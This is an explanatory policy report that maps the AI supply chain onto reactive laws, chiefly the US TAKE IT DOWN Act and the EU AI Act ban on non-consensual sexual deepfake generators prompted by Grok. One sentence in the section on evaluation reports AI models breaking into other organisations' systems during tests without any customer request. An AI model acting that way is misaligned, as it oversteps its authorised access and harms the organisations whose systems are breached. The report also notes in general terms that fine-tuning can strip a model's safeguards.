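# Which layers of the AI supply chain do reactive AI laws regulate?

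## The supply chain of an AI product and how to tell which layer a law regulates

Legislators often draft AI laws in response to a visible harm, such as a student sharing a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake picture or video made with AI) of a classmate, a robocall imitating a politician's voice, or a teenager dying by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. They face considerable pressure to act. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits in US courts against AI developers over alleged chatbot harms, many of them involving children.

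Reactive AI laws regulate different parties. One statute punishes the person who posted an edited picture, another puts duties on the website that hosts it, and a third regulates the company that sells the editing tool. The firm that trained the underlying model comes earlier in the supply chain, and rules against the gravest dangers of AI, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, apply to its training and testing. To find out whether any law written after an incident also covers that firm, one has to check each statute against a map of who does what in the supply chain.

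### From the training run to the published picture

The organisations that together produce an AI product form its supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes such chains as groups of actors who each control one part of a technology's production, deployment or use, with data flowing between them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's work. The actor that receives it is downstream.

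An imaginary portrait-editing app starts with a laboratory, the model developer, which collects a very large set of captioned pictures and trains an image model on them. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what picture the model draws for a given instruction. In its 2023 work on the value chain of general-purpose AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that a model developer usually designs and trains the model and sometimes does risk management and quality control not tied to a particular use.

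A small studio then downloads the weights from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download. It fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on portraits and adds a screen where a customer can mark part of a photograph and describe what should replace it. The studio is the tool maker. A photo company licenses the resulting editor, runs it on rented servers and sells subscriptions, which makes it the deployer, the business that offers the AI service to the public. (The usual term in US chatbot laws is "operator".) An app store delivers the app to phones. A customer, who is the user, uploads a photograph of a colleague, types an instruction and posts the result on a social network. The app store and the social network are distributors, and so is a telephone carrier when the output is a cloned voice on a call.

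| Layer | In the portrait app | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The laboratory | Training data, weights, tests before release, licence terms |
| Tool maker | The studio | Fine-tuning, features, filters built into the editor |
| Deployer | The photo company | Sign-up rules, refused instructions, logs |
| Distributor | The app store and the social network | Listing, hosting, removal |
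| User | The customer | The photograph, the instruction, the decision to publish |

The colleague in the photograph is not in any layer of the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls someone in that position a recipient, a person who experiences what an AI system does but had no part in producing it. Reactive laws exist largely for the benefit of recipients, but they impose duties on other people.

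*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) divides the supply chain more finely, into seven types of actor. These include the suppliers of computing power and data, whom the five layers leave out because they start at the training run. The paper also gives figures that suggest how crowded the middle of the chain is. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified copies of earlier ones. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

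Fine-tuning a model typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and researchers have shown that it can remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its abilities intact. The studio in the example could therefore undo precautions that the laboratory took. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, have helped people make more realistic deepfakes. But Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of concrete harm from a modified model, and could not tell whether the deepfakes in the news came from modified models. Similarly, a legislator who reacts to a picture can see who the victim is and perhaps who posted it, but can rarely tell from the picture whether the laboratory, the studio or the photo company could have prevented it.

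### One company in several layers

The portrait app example gives each layer to a separate business for clarity, but a real company can occupy several. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a supplier of models to other firms and the deployer of ChatGPT. It is also a distributor, because it runs a store where other people share applications built on its models. Large cloud companies train models, rent out the servers on which their competitors' models run, and sell finished products to consumers. Data also move back up the supply chain when a provider uses what its customers type to improve its next model.

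For this reason, Cen and colleagues prefer to describe the supply chain as a network. They mapped it using more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, though their search started from 36 large model providers and its coverage is best around them. Engler and Renda (2022) had made a related criticism of the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which assumed that one entity puts a given system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven configurations that the draft had to handle.

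A law that binds chatbot operators will bind OpenAI, because OpenAI operates ChatGPT, but that does not mean the law regulates how OpenAI trains models. The duty attaches to OpenAI's role as an operator. A useful test is whether the law would bind a laboratory that only trains models and licenses the weights. If it would not, the law does not regulate the model developer layer, even if some laboratories must comply with it in another role. Likewise, a duty that falls on a small company running a service on someone else's model is a deployer's duty.

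Under some laws, a company can move from one role to another. For example, a deployer can become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, and take on heavier obligations, by putting its own name or trademark on a system (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). The roles stay fairly clear when an AI system is built for a single task, because the developer knows the final use and often works with the customer on it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) attributes the blurring of roles to general-purpose models, whose makers cannot foresee many of the eventual uses.

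A legal duty should fall on someone who can carry it out. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, perhaps the firms one step further on, and little beyond that. The laboratory does not know who the photo company's customers are, and the photo company does not know what was in the training data. The draft AI Act, as it stood in 2023, could make a business far down the chain responsible for training and testing it had no means of inspecting, while the firm that controlled them had no duties. Cobbe and colleagues warned that such businesses would just pretend to comply. The Act as adopted partly answers this criticism by setting separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*,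 2026).

### Reading a statute for its layer

Five features of the text usually determine which layer a law regulates, and the first is the defined term for whoever bears the duty. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* observes that the reach of recent US state laws depends on such definitions. The terms themselves are poor guides, so one has to read how each law defines them. "Deployer" is the most misleading. In the AI Act it means a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues, who find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful, use it for the firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose, which is the tool maker in the five-layer scheme. "Provider" in the AI Act means whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, so it can cover both the laboratory and the studio.

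The next test is which act triggers the duty. This matters most for the many criminal statutes that apply to "any person", because the act then shows which layer the statute regulates. Users publish pictures, distributors fail to remove them after a complaint, deployers offer a service to residents of a state, and only model developers and tool makers train models.

The verb generally also determines the third feature, when in the product's life the duty applies: during training, before release, while the service runs, or once the output is in circulation. But the required work can happen at a different stage from the one the verb names. For example, a law might forbid a company to offer a chatbot unless someone has tested it, so the offer triggers the law but the testing happens earlier.

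A law can exempt a layer without saying so by requiring a particular mental state. Suppose a statute punishes anyone who "knowingly" helps to distribute a sexual image of a person without consent. Its wording covers everyone in the supply chain, but a prosecutor could seldom prove that the laboratory knew about the image, because the laboratory never saw it and, given the accountability horizon, probably never will. Companies are easier to reach through a standard of care, such as a duty to take reasonable measures, because nobody has to prove that the firm knew about the particular image or conversation.

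The last question is who enforces the law. A prosecutor or an attorney general can act for the public, and a regulator may be able to demand documents before anyone is hurt. A private lawsuit requires an injured plaintiff, so it normally comes after the harm.

Distributors that are sued can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Act, a federal statute under which an online service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*). The protection does not cover content that the service developed itself. AI output is hard to classify under this rule because, as The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) argues, neither the user who wrote the prompt nor the machine is its sole author. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the statute provides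 a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objected that the whole value of the protection was early dismissal, since the cost of a lawsuit is enough to make a website take down lawful material.

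The other standing limit is the First Amendment, which forbids US legislatures to abridge the freedom of speech. It restrains lawsuits over speech as well as statutes, because a court award of damages is also government action. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* draws this point from the Supreme Court's libel cases. Rules aimed at conduct are easier to justify. Under *United States v. O'Brien*, a law may incidentally burden expression if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than that interest requires. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* applies this test to AI.

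California's new companion-chatbot law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", requires those who make chatbots available to users in California to take "reasonable measures" to prevent certain communications with minors, such as encouragement of suicide. The main requirements start on July 1, 2027. Officials can fine violators, and individuals can sue them. This description comes from *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, published by FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes the law, but FIRE's objections concern what the law restricts and hardly affect which layer it regulates. The duty begins when someone makes a chatbot available and lasts as long as the service runs, so the law regulates the deployer layer. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot has to comply, and may well retrain its model to do so, but it can choose another method.

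SB 942, a law on labelling AI-made media that California enacted in September 2024, covers more kinds of companies. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it requires providers of image, video and audio generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users to offer a tool that detects their own output, give users the option of a visible mark, and always build a hidden mark into the output. A later bill, AB 853, postponed those duties to August 2, 2026 and added others for large online platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and similar devices from January 2028. The scheme therefore regulates the tool maker and the distributor from different dates, as well as a manufacturer outside the AI supply chain. If the portrait app has 50,000 customers, the rule for generators does not apply to it, and the picture of the colleague carries no mark unless someone adds one voluntarily.

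### Five questions about every law

Finding the layer tells a reader who has to act. It leaves open how close a law comes to the rules that governments use against catastrophic risk, which the frontier-model laws define, with variations, as a risk of mass casualties or of damage of about a billion dollars or more. Five questions measure that distance:

1. Does the law bind the model developer, in that role?
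2. Does it apply during training?
3. Does it require evaluation before release? Evaluation is structured testing of a model or product for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour.
4. Does it use a compute threshold or a capability threshold? A compute threshold is a trigger set by the number of operations that went into training (10^26 in US state laws on frontier models). A capability threshold depends on what the model can do in tests, such as finding flaws in software.
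5. Does it address catastrophic harm?

Training and evaluation matter because a model can have dangerous abilities before anyone deploys it. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can do so as soon as its training ends. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer's own staff can use it inside the company for months without any public release. Testing also carries risks. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, though no customer had asked them to. Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (2026) discusses these incidents. A duty that begins when a company offers a service to the public comes too late for all of these cases.

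A law can get a yes on some of these questions and a no on others. For example, a legislature could require a company to test a children's chatbot for conversations about self-harm before launch, which earns a yes on evaluation, without placing any duty on the firm that trained the model. SB 942 gets a no on all five. It binds a laboratory only if the laboratory also runs a popular generator, and its numerical threshold is based on the number of visitors, not on how powerful the model is. By contrast, the strictest tier of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", whose developers must evaluate them and secure them against attack, as Williams and colleagues summarise it.

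### When a law counts as reactive

A law counts as reactive if its sponsors introduced it after a specific incident and that incident is cited in the law's name, its findings (the opening clauses in which a legislature gives its reasons) or a committee analysis (the memo that staff write for legislators before a vote). Timing alone proves very little, because almost any AI statute of the past few years came after some scandal.

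A law's name is the easiest evidence to find that it is reactive. Adam's Law refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, as NPR reported. The bill came the following year. Findings and committee analyses are harder to find but can be equally good evidence if they cite an event and not just a trend. In 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a resolution asking Congress to phase out Section 230, and linked it to a day of remembrance for victims of social media. That ties the resolution to victims in general, not to a particular event. The resolution would also bind nobody, because it is only a request. Pending bills and voluntary pledges can likewise be reactive without imposing a duty on any layer. Executive orders direct government agencies, so what they require of companies needs checking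 in each case.

The AI Act does not count as reactive, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The EU did not adopt it until June 2024, after ChatGPT had made chatbots widely known and many deepfakes had circulated. Later amendments to an older bill are harder to classify. If a legislature adds a clause after an incident and cites the incident in its record as the reason, the clause is reactive even though the rest of the bill is not.

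Other laws fall in between. Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose 13-year-old daughter died in 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots, approached state lawmakers to help design protections for minors. When a bereaved parent helps draft a law, that is good evidence that the law is connected to the death, and strong evidence if the official record mentions the parent's role. The evidence is weaker for bills that copy another state's statute. NPR found that chatbot bills introduced in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington in 2026 largely followed California's SB 243 of 2025. A death may have prompted SB 243, but that doesn't show that one prompted the bills based on it, which need separate evidence.

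The test also doesn't show who chose a law's wording. Technology companies were heavily involved in drafting many of the state chatbot bills, and some that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. An incident can prompt a legislature to act but have little to do with which companies the law binds.

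## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: duties on people who post and platforms that host

In October 2023, high school students in Texas and New Jersey took photos from classmates' public social media profiles and ran them through "nudify" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces the federal law to these incidents and to a June 2024 hearing where the families of two victims asked Congress to act. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had unveiled the bill on June 18, 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. The Senate passed it on February 13, 2025, the House passed it on April 28, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

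The Act counts as reactive because of its legislative record. The families spoke at the hearing, and at the signing Cruz credited both girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, by name, as the White House's *ICYMI* (2025) records. He also credited other people, so the school cases were probably not the only ones that mattered to the sponsors. The Act's text contains no findings, and its full name (the Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks Act) does not refer to a victim.

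### The crime of publishing

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) added a crime to the Communications Act that applies to "any person" who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate picture of an identifiable individual. The picture can be real or a "digital forgery", meaning one that someone made or altered with software, including AI. A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the forgery from an authentic picture, so an obvious cartoon does not qualify.

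If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

Someone who agrees to be pictured, or who sends the picture to a partner, has not thereby consented to its publication. For real pictures of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person pictured could reasonably expect privacy. If the person is under 18, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire.

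Threats are also crimes if their purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison terms are:

| Offence | Picture of an adult | Picture of a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real picture or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real picture | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A court can also impose a fine. When it sentences someone for publishing, it must order restitution and forfeiture of any proceeds and any personal property used in the crime, which could include a phone.

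The law firm Latham & Watkins judged in *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025) that this part of the Act appears to be aimed at people who post pictures, not at platforms. Most of the early cases fit that reading. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes and posted sexual images made from the faces of boys in the community. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, but the case concerned only what he did with them.

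In September a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act probably accounts for little of that sentence, since he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Two more men face up to two years each for allegedly posting albums of deepfake pornography, one showing about 90 women and the other about 50 (Justice Department, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*).

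These defendants are accused or convicted of targeting many people. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole Fake Images and Real Victims* described the early prosecutions as a test of the law and doubted that the law would prevent isolated cases. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) quotes Court Watch's reasoning that as long as AI models that can nudify people are available, ex-boyfriends, classmates and strangers will use them. The incidents that led to the Act were isolated cases of this kind.

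Prosecutors have also used the Act's criminal provision against a website. In June 2026 federal authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had carried hundreds of thousands of deepfake sexual images and videos of famous women, after a judge found probable cause that someone was using the domains to violate the Act (the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). The provision can therefore apply to a distributor that specialises in such material, but it fits an ordinary social network poorly, because the network would have to knowingly publish a particular picture to commit the crime. The Act also extends an older defence in the Communications Act to companies that only provide access or a connection to a network they do not control.

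### What platforms must do

Section 3 of the Act puts a separate duty on distributors, which it calls "covered platforms". These are websites, online services and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish, curate, host or make available nonconsensual intimate pictures as part of their business. Broadband providers and email are exempt. So are services that mainly offer content they have selected themselves, such as a news site with a comment section, unless such pictures are a regular part of their business.

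The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part. Its business guidance lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms as examples of covered platforms. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, think the definition applies to each service separately, so a company can be covered for one forum even if its main business is something else.

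Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process and explain it in plain language. A valid request must be in writing and contain:

1. the signature of the person in the picture, or of someone authorised to act for them;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information;
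4. contact details.

The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. It must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), notes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable efforts.

The word "identical" matters more, because the Act does not require platforms to look for altered copies, whatever technology they have. Platforms often find copies by comparing hashes, short digital fingerprints of a file. *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry* (Thakker, 2026) points out that even a slight edit changes an image's hash, and that AI can produce thousands of altered versions, each needing its own request. Orrick mentions perceptual hashing, which can recognise altered copies. The Act also does not require platforms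 to search for anything before a request arrives, and the FTC only suggests hashing as a way to stop removed pictures from reappearing.

A platform that fails to reasonably comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act gives victims no right to sue the platform. NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the Act, urges Congress in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) to also pass the DEFIANCE Act. That bill would let victims sue people who distribute or threaten to distribute AI-generated sexual images of them, so it too mostly targets users.

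### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that ignore a valid request or have no process for making one.

A day later, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. These letters are the closest the Act has come to the makers of the pictures. In the template it published, the FTC (2026) tells each company that it appears to be a covered platform and has failed to give people a way to request removal of pictures "appearing on the platform". The agency does not treat making the pictures as a violation of the Act in the template, and it says that it has reached no formal determination. *ABA Journal*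 described the letters more broadly, as warnings to stop offering the tools.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case under the Act by early December 2026. In September it was still asking the public for reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The closest case came in October, when a court granted the agency a temporary restraining order against Digital Forensics Corporation. The FTC alleges that the firm misled victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate pictures) into paying at least $60 million for help. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 12-16, 2026)* (2026) does not include the TAKE IT DOWN Act in its list of the laws on which the complaint is based.

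### One fake nude, followed through the supply chain

Suppose a 15-year-old pupil uploads a classmate's holiday photo to a nudify app, then posts the resulting fake nude on a social network to humiliate the classmate. One company makes and runs the app, using an image model that a laboratory trained.

| Party | Layer | Duty under the Act | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | User | Not to publish the picture or threaten to | Posting it, or making the threat |
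| App company | Tool maker and deployer | None for making the picture; a removal process if the app is a covered platform | Pictures published on its own service |
| Laboratory | Model developer | None | Nothing |
| Social network | Distributor | Removal of the picture and known identical copies within 48 hours | A valid request |

The pupil committed the offence involving a minor by publishing the picture online, because the Act has no exception for publishers who are children. If the picture is explicit enough to count as child pornography under federal law, the Act's offence no longer applies and prosecutors would have to use the older, separate laws on that material. Making the picture did not violate the Act, and a pupil who only passes around a phone with the picture on it has not used an online service to publish anything.

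Whether the app company has any duty depends on how the app works. If it displays customers' pictures in a public gallery, it may well be a covered platform. If it only sends the result back to the pupil, probably no one could make a valid request, because a request must identify a picture "published on the covered platform". A company that has to remove pictures can still make new ones without violating this Act. General federal rules on complicity might apply to a company that meant to help a customer commit the crime, but that intent would be hard to prove.

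The Act places no duty on the laboratory that develops the model. No provision covers training a model, releasing its weights or licensing it to an app company. The body of the Act mentions artificial intelligence once, in the definition of a digital forgery, as a way of making the picture. App stores do not have to delist the nudify app, because a removal request can cover only pictures. Legislators have since proposed or passed bans on the tools that generate the pictures, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made the debate over such bans more urgent.

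The social network does not have to act until the classmate or an authorised person, such as a parent, contacts it. If a parent files a valid request at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the network has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to remove the picture. By then other pupils may have saved it, and if one of them crops it and posts it again, the parent may have to file a new request.

### Over-removal and false requests

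Miers accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", arguing that it makes removal the safe choice for platforms. A platform has 48 hours to decide and risks a penalty of up to $53,088 if it wrongly leaves a picture up, but it is immune from claims for removing a lawful picture if it acted in good faith on facts that made the publication look unlawful. Thakker adds that the Act requires no verification of requests, so a third party could use them to take down a sex worker's lawful advertisements. The Act does not require platforms to notify the person who posted the picture or to offer an appeal.

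The removal duty is also broader than the crime. It contains no exception for matters of public concern and does not depend on harm, so a platform might have to take down a picture that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing.

Cruz and the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Senator Amy Klobuchar, have defended the Act mainly by pointing to the victims and the Act's wide support. At the signing, Cruz said that big technology companies would no longer be able to "turn a blind eye". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) cites the unanimous Senate vote and the backing of more than 120 organisations, including victims' groups, police and technology companies. This support is a reason to think the problem is real, but it does not answer the objection about false requests.

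The sponsors have a better reply in the Act's text. A request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief, and platforms are penalized for failing to "reasonably comply", which should leave them some room to refuse an obviously false claim. How much room is unclear, so a cautious company may comply anyway.

Thakker's main evidence is FOSTA-SESTA, an earlier US law that made platforms liable for facilitating prostitution. After that law, several websites banned sex workers altogether. The comparison suggests that over-removal is likely under the new Act, but this is still a prediction. Miers wrote almost a year before the removal duty began, and Thakker gives no count of wrongful removals under the Act.

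### The five questions

The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't impose duties on model developers as developers. None of its duties apply during training, and it doesn't require anyone to evaluate a model or an app before release. It has no compute or capability threshold, so the same rules apply to a picture from a small free model and one from the most powerful model. The harm it addresses is grave for the person in the picture, but it is not catastrophic in the sense used in frontier-model laws.

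## Bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Within days, people used it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Regulators said some of the images showed minors and amounted to child sexual abuse material.

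Estimates of how many sexual images Grok made vary widely. According to Briefly, the Paris non-profit AI Forensics counted at least 6,700 on January 5 and 6, while Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* links Grok to millions. At the lower rate, Grok would have taken about ten months to make one million images, so either AI Forensics counted only part of the output or the figure of millions is too high.

The first response was to limit Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer called this an affront to victims, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines also temporarily banned it, according to Reuters (2026). By January 15, X had told the British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from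 making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open.

### Which of xAI's roles regulators investigated

xAI trained Grok and offered it to the public as a standalone app. It had also bought X in March 2025, so a single corporate group was the model developer, tool maker, deployer and distributor. Some accounts confuse these roles. For example, Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, names X as Grok's developer, while Sharecast News (2026) correctly names xAI.

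Ofcom contacted both X and xAI at the start of January, according to NTD's *UK, EU Demand Answers From X*, but the formal investigation it opened on January 12 was into X. The investigation concerns X's duty under the UK's Online Safety Act to protect people from illegal content on its service, which is a distributor's duty.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires X to assess and mitigate the risks of its services, and the Commission was examining whether X had done so for Grok's functions on the platform. The case concerns X as a deployer, because it chose to offer the tool, and as a distributor, because of how it handled the pictures. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) reports that the Commission was also examining Grok's use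 in X's recommender systems, which choose the posts that people see.

| Investigation | Main role it addressed |
|---|---|
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Distributor |
| European Commission, DSA | Distributor and deployer |
| Paris prosecutor, spread of sexual deepfakes on X | Distributor |
| British and Irish data protection authorities | Whoever decided how to use people's data |

The Record reported the Paris case, and the law firm Paul Weiss lists the two data protection investigations. Data protection law could in principle cover xAI as a model developer, since training an image model can involve photographs of real people. But it covers personal data in general and has no specific rules on what an image model may be able to generate.

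The DSA also has a gap because, as Tech Policy Press points out, it can deal with an AI tool inside a large platform, such as Grok, but not with a standalone nudify app that falls outside its scope. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the new ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

### How the ban got into the AI Act

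The EU added its ban to an existing bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed the bill on November 19, 2025, a month before the Grok update, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its deadlines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, reports that national governments added the ban to their draft position at the last minute in March 2026, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the package.

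Centre-right and centre-left groups in the European Parliament reached their own deal on March 11. The Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The amending law entered into force on July 27, and the ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Cooley notes that the ban does not exempt systems already on the market.

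Whether the ban is reactive depends on how strictly one applies the test. The sequence of events strongly suggests that Grok prompted the ban, which probably would not have passed in this package otherwise. But the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the numbered paragraphs that explain why the EU adopted the law, refer to the "widespread use" of the banned systems and do not mention Grok or any particular incident. The rest of the package clearly isn't reactive, because the Commission proposed it for other reasons.

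### What the ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices that the EU prohibits. One of its two new entries covers AI systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

Summaries of the EU ban differ on which systems it covers. Headlines about "nudification apps", such as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, suggest that it covers only tools mainly intended for undressing people. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a wider ban that also covers systems without reasonable safety measures.

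The wider reading is right. Under the new paragraph 1a, a provider may not put a system on the EU market, or into service there, if it meets either of these tests:

- **Purpose test:** making the prohibited material is what the system is intended for.
- **Safeguards test:** the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

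The safeguards test is the one that matters for general image generators. A generator would not fail it over a single unusual result, because the result has to be reproducible. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) points out that the ability to generate images of naked people is not enough to fail it either. Grok would probably have failed the test in early January 2026, because many people got sexual images from it without modifying anything.

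The ban on intimate images of adults covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, even if the colleague finds it humiliating. Some of the pictures that people called "sexualised" during the Grok scandal may therefore have been outside the ban. The ban also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and edits to an existing nude photo that expose nothing more, such as a new background or better contrast. An app can lawfully make intimate images of people who consent, but an app intended for that should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

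### Who is bound

The ban applies to both providers and deployers, but under different tests. The test for providers considers what a system is for and what it can foreseeably do. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A deployer can therefore use an unsafe image generator to make holiday posters, and does not violate the ban if a system produces a prohibited image by accident.

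The AI Act and the five-layer scheme define "deployer" differently. A gossip website that makes fake nudes of a politician is a deployer under the Act but a user in the five-layer scheme. A company that develops an image editor and offers it to the public is the provider under the Act, and both the tool maker and the deployer in the five-layer scheme.

Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore generally does not cover a pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo, though national criminal law may. Nor does the ban bind app stores and social networks merely because they carry an app or a picture. That helps explain why, on the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search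 and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. Stanciuc thus goes too far in writing that the ban applies "at every level of the chain" and covers anyone who uses an app to make this material.

National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, share enforcement. The AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions. The office can inspect a company's premises and order it to give access to its AI systems. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

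The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €70 million, but a nudify app with a turnover of €2 million could pay no more than €140,000.

### Safeguards that change how a model is trained

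Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards that a provider could use. Two of them belong to the training stage.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who can best apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing unsuitable pictures from the training data, so that the model has less to learn from | Model developer |
| Refusal training | Training the model to turn down requests for the material | Model developer, or a tool maker that fine-tunes |
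| Prompt controls | Checking and blocking requests before the model answers | Tool maker or deployer |
| Output filters | Checking the finished picture and withholding it if it is prohibited | Tool maker or deployer |
| Usage restrictions | Forbidding such use in the terms of service | Deployer |
| Abuse detection and complaints | Finding misuse and acting on reports of it | Deployer |

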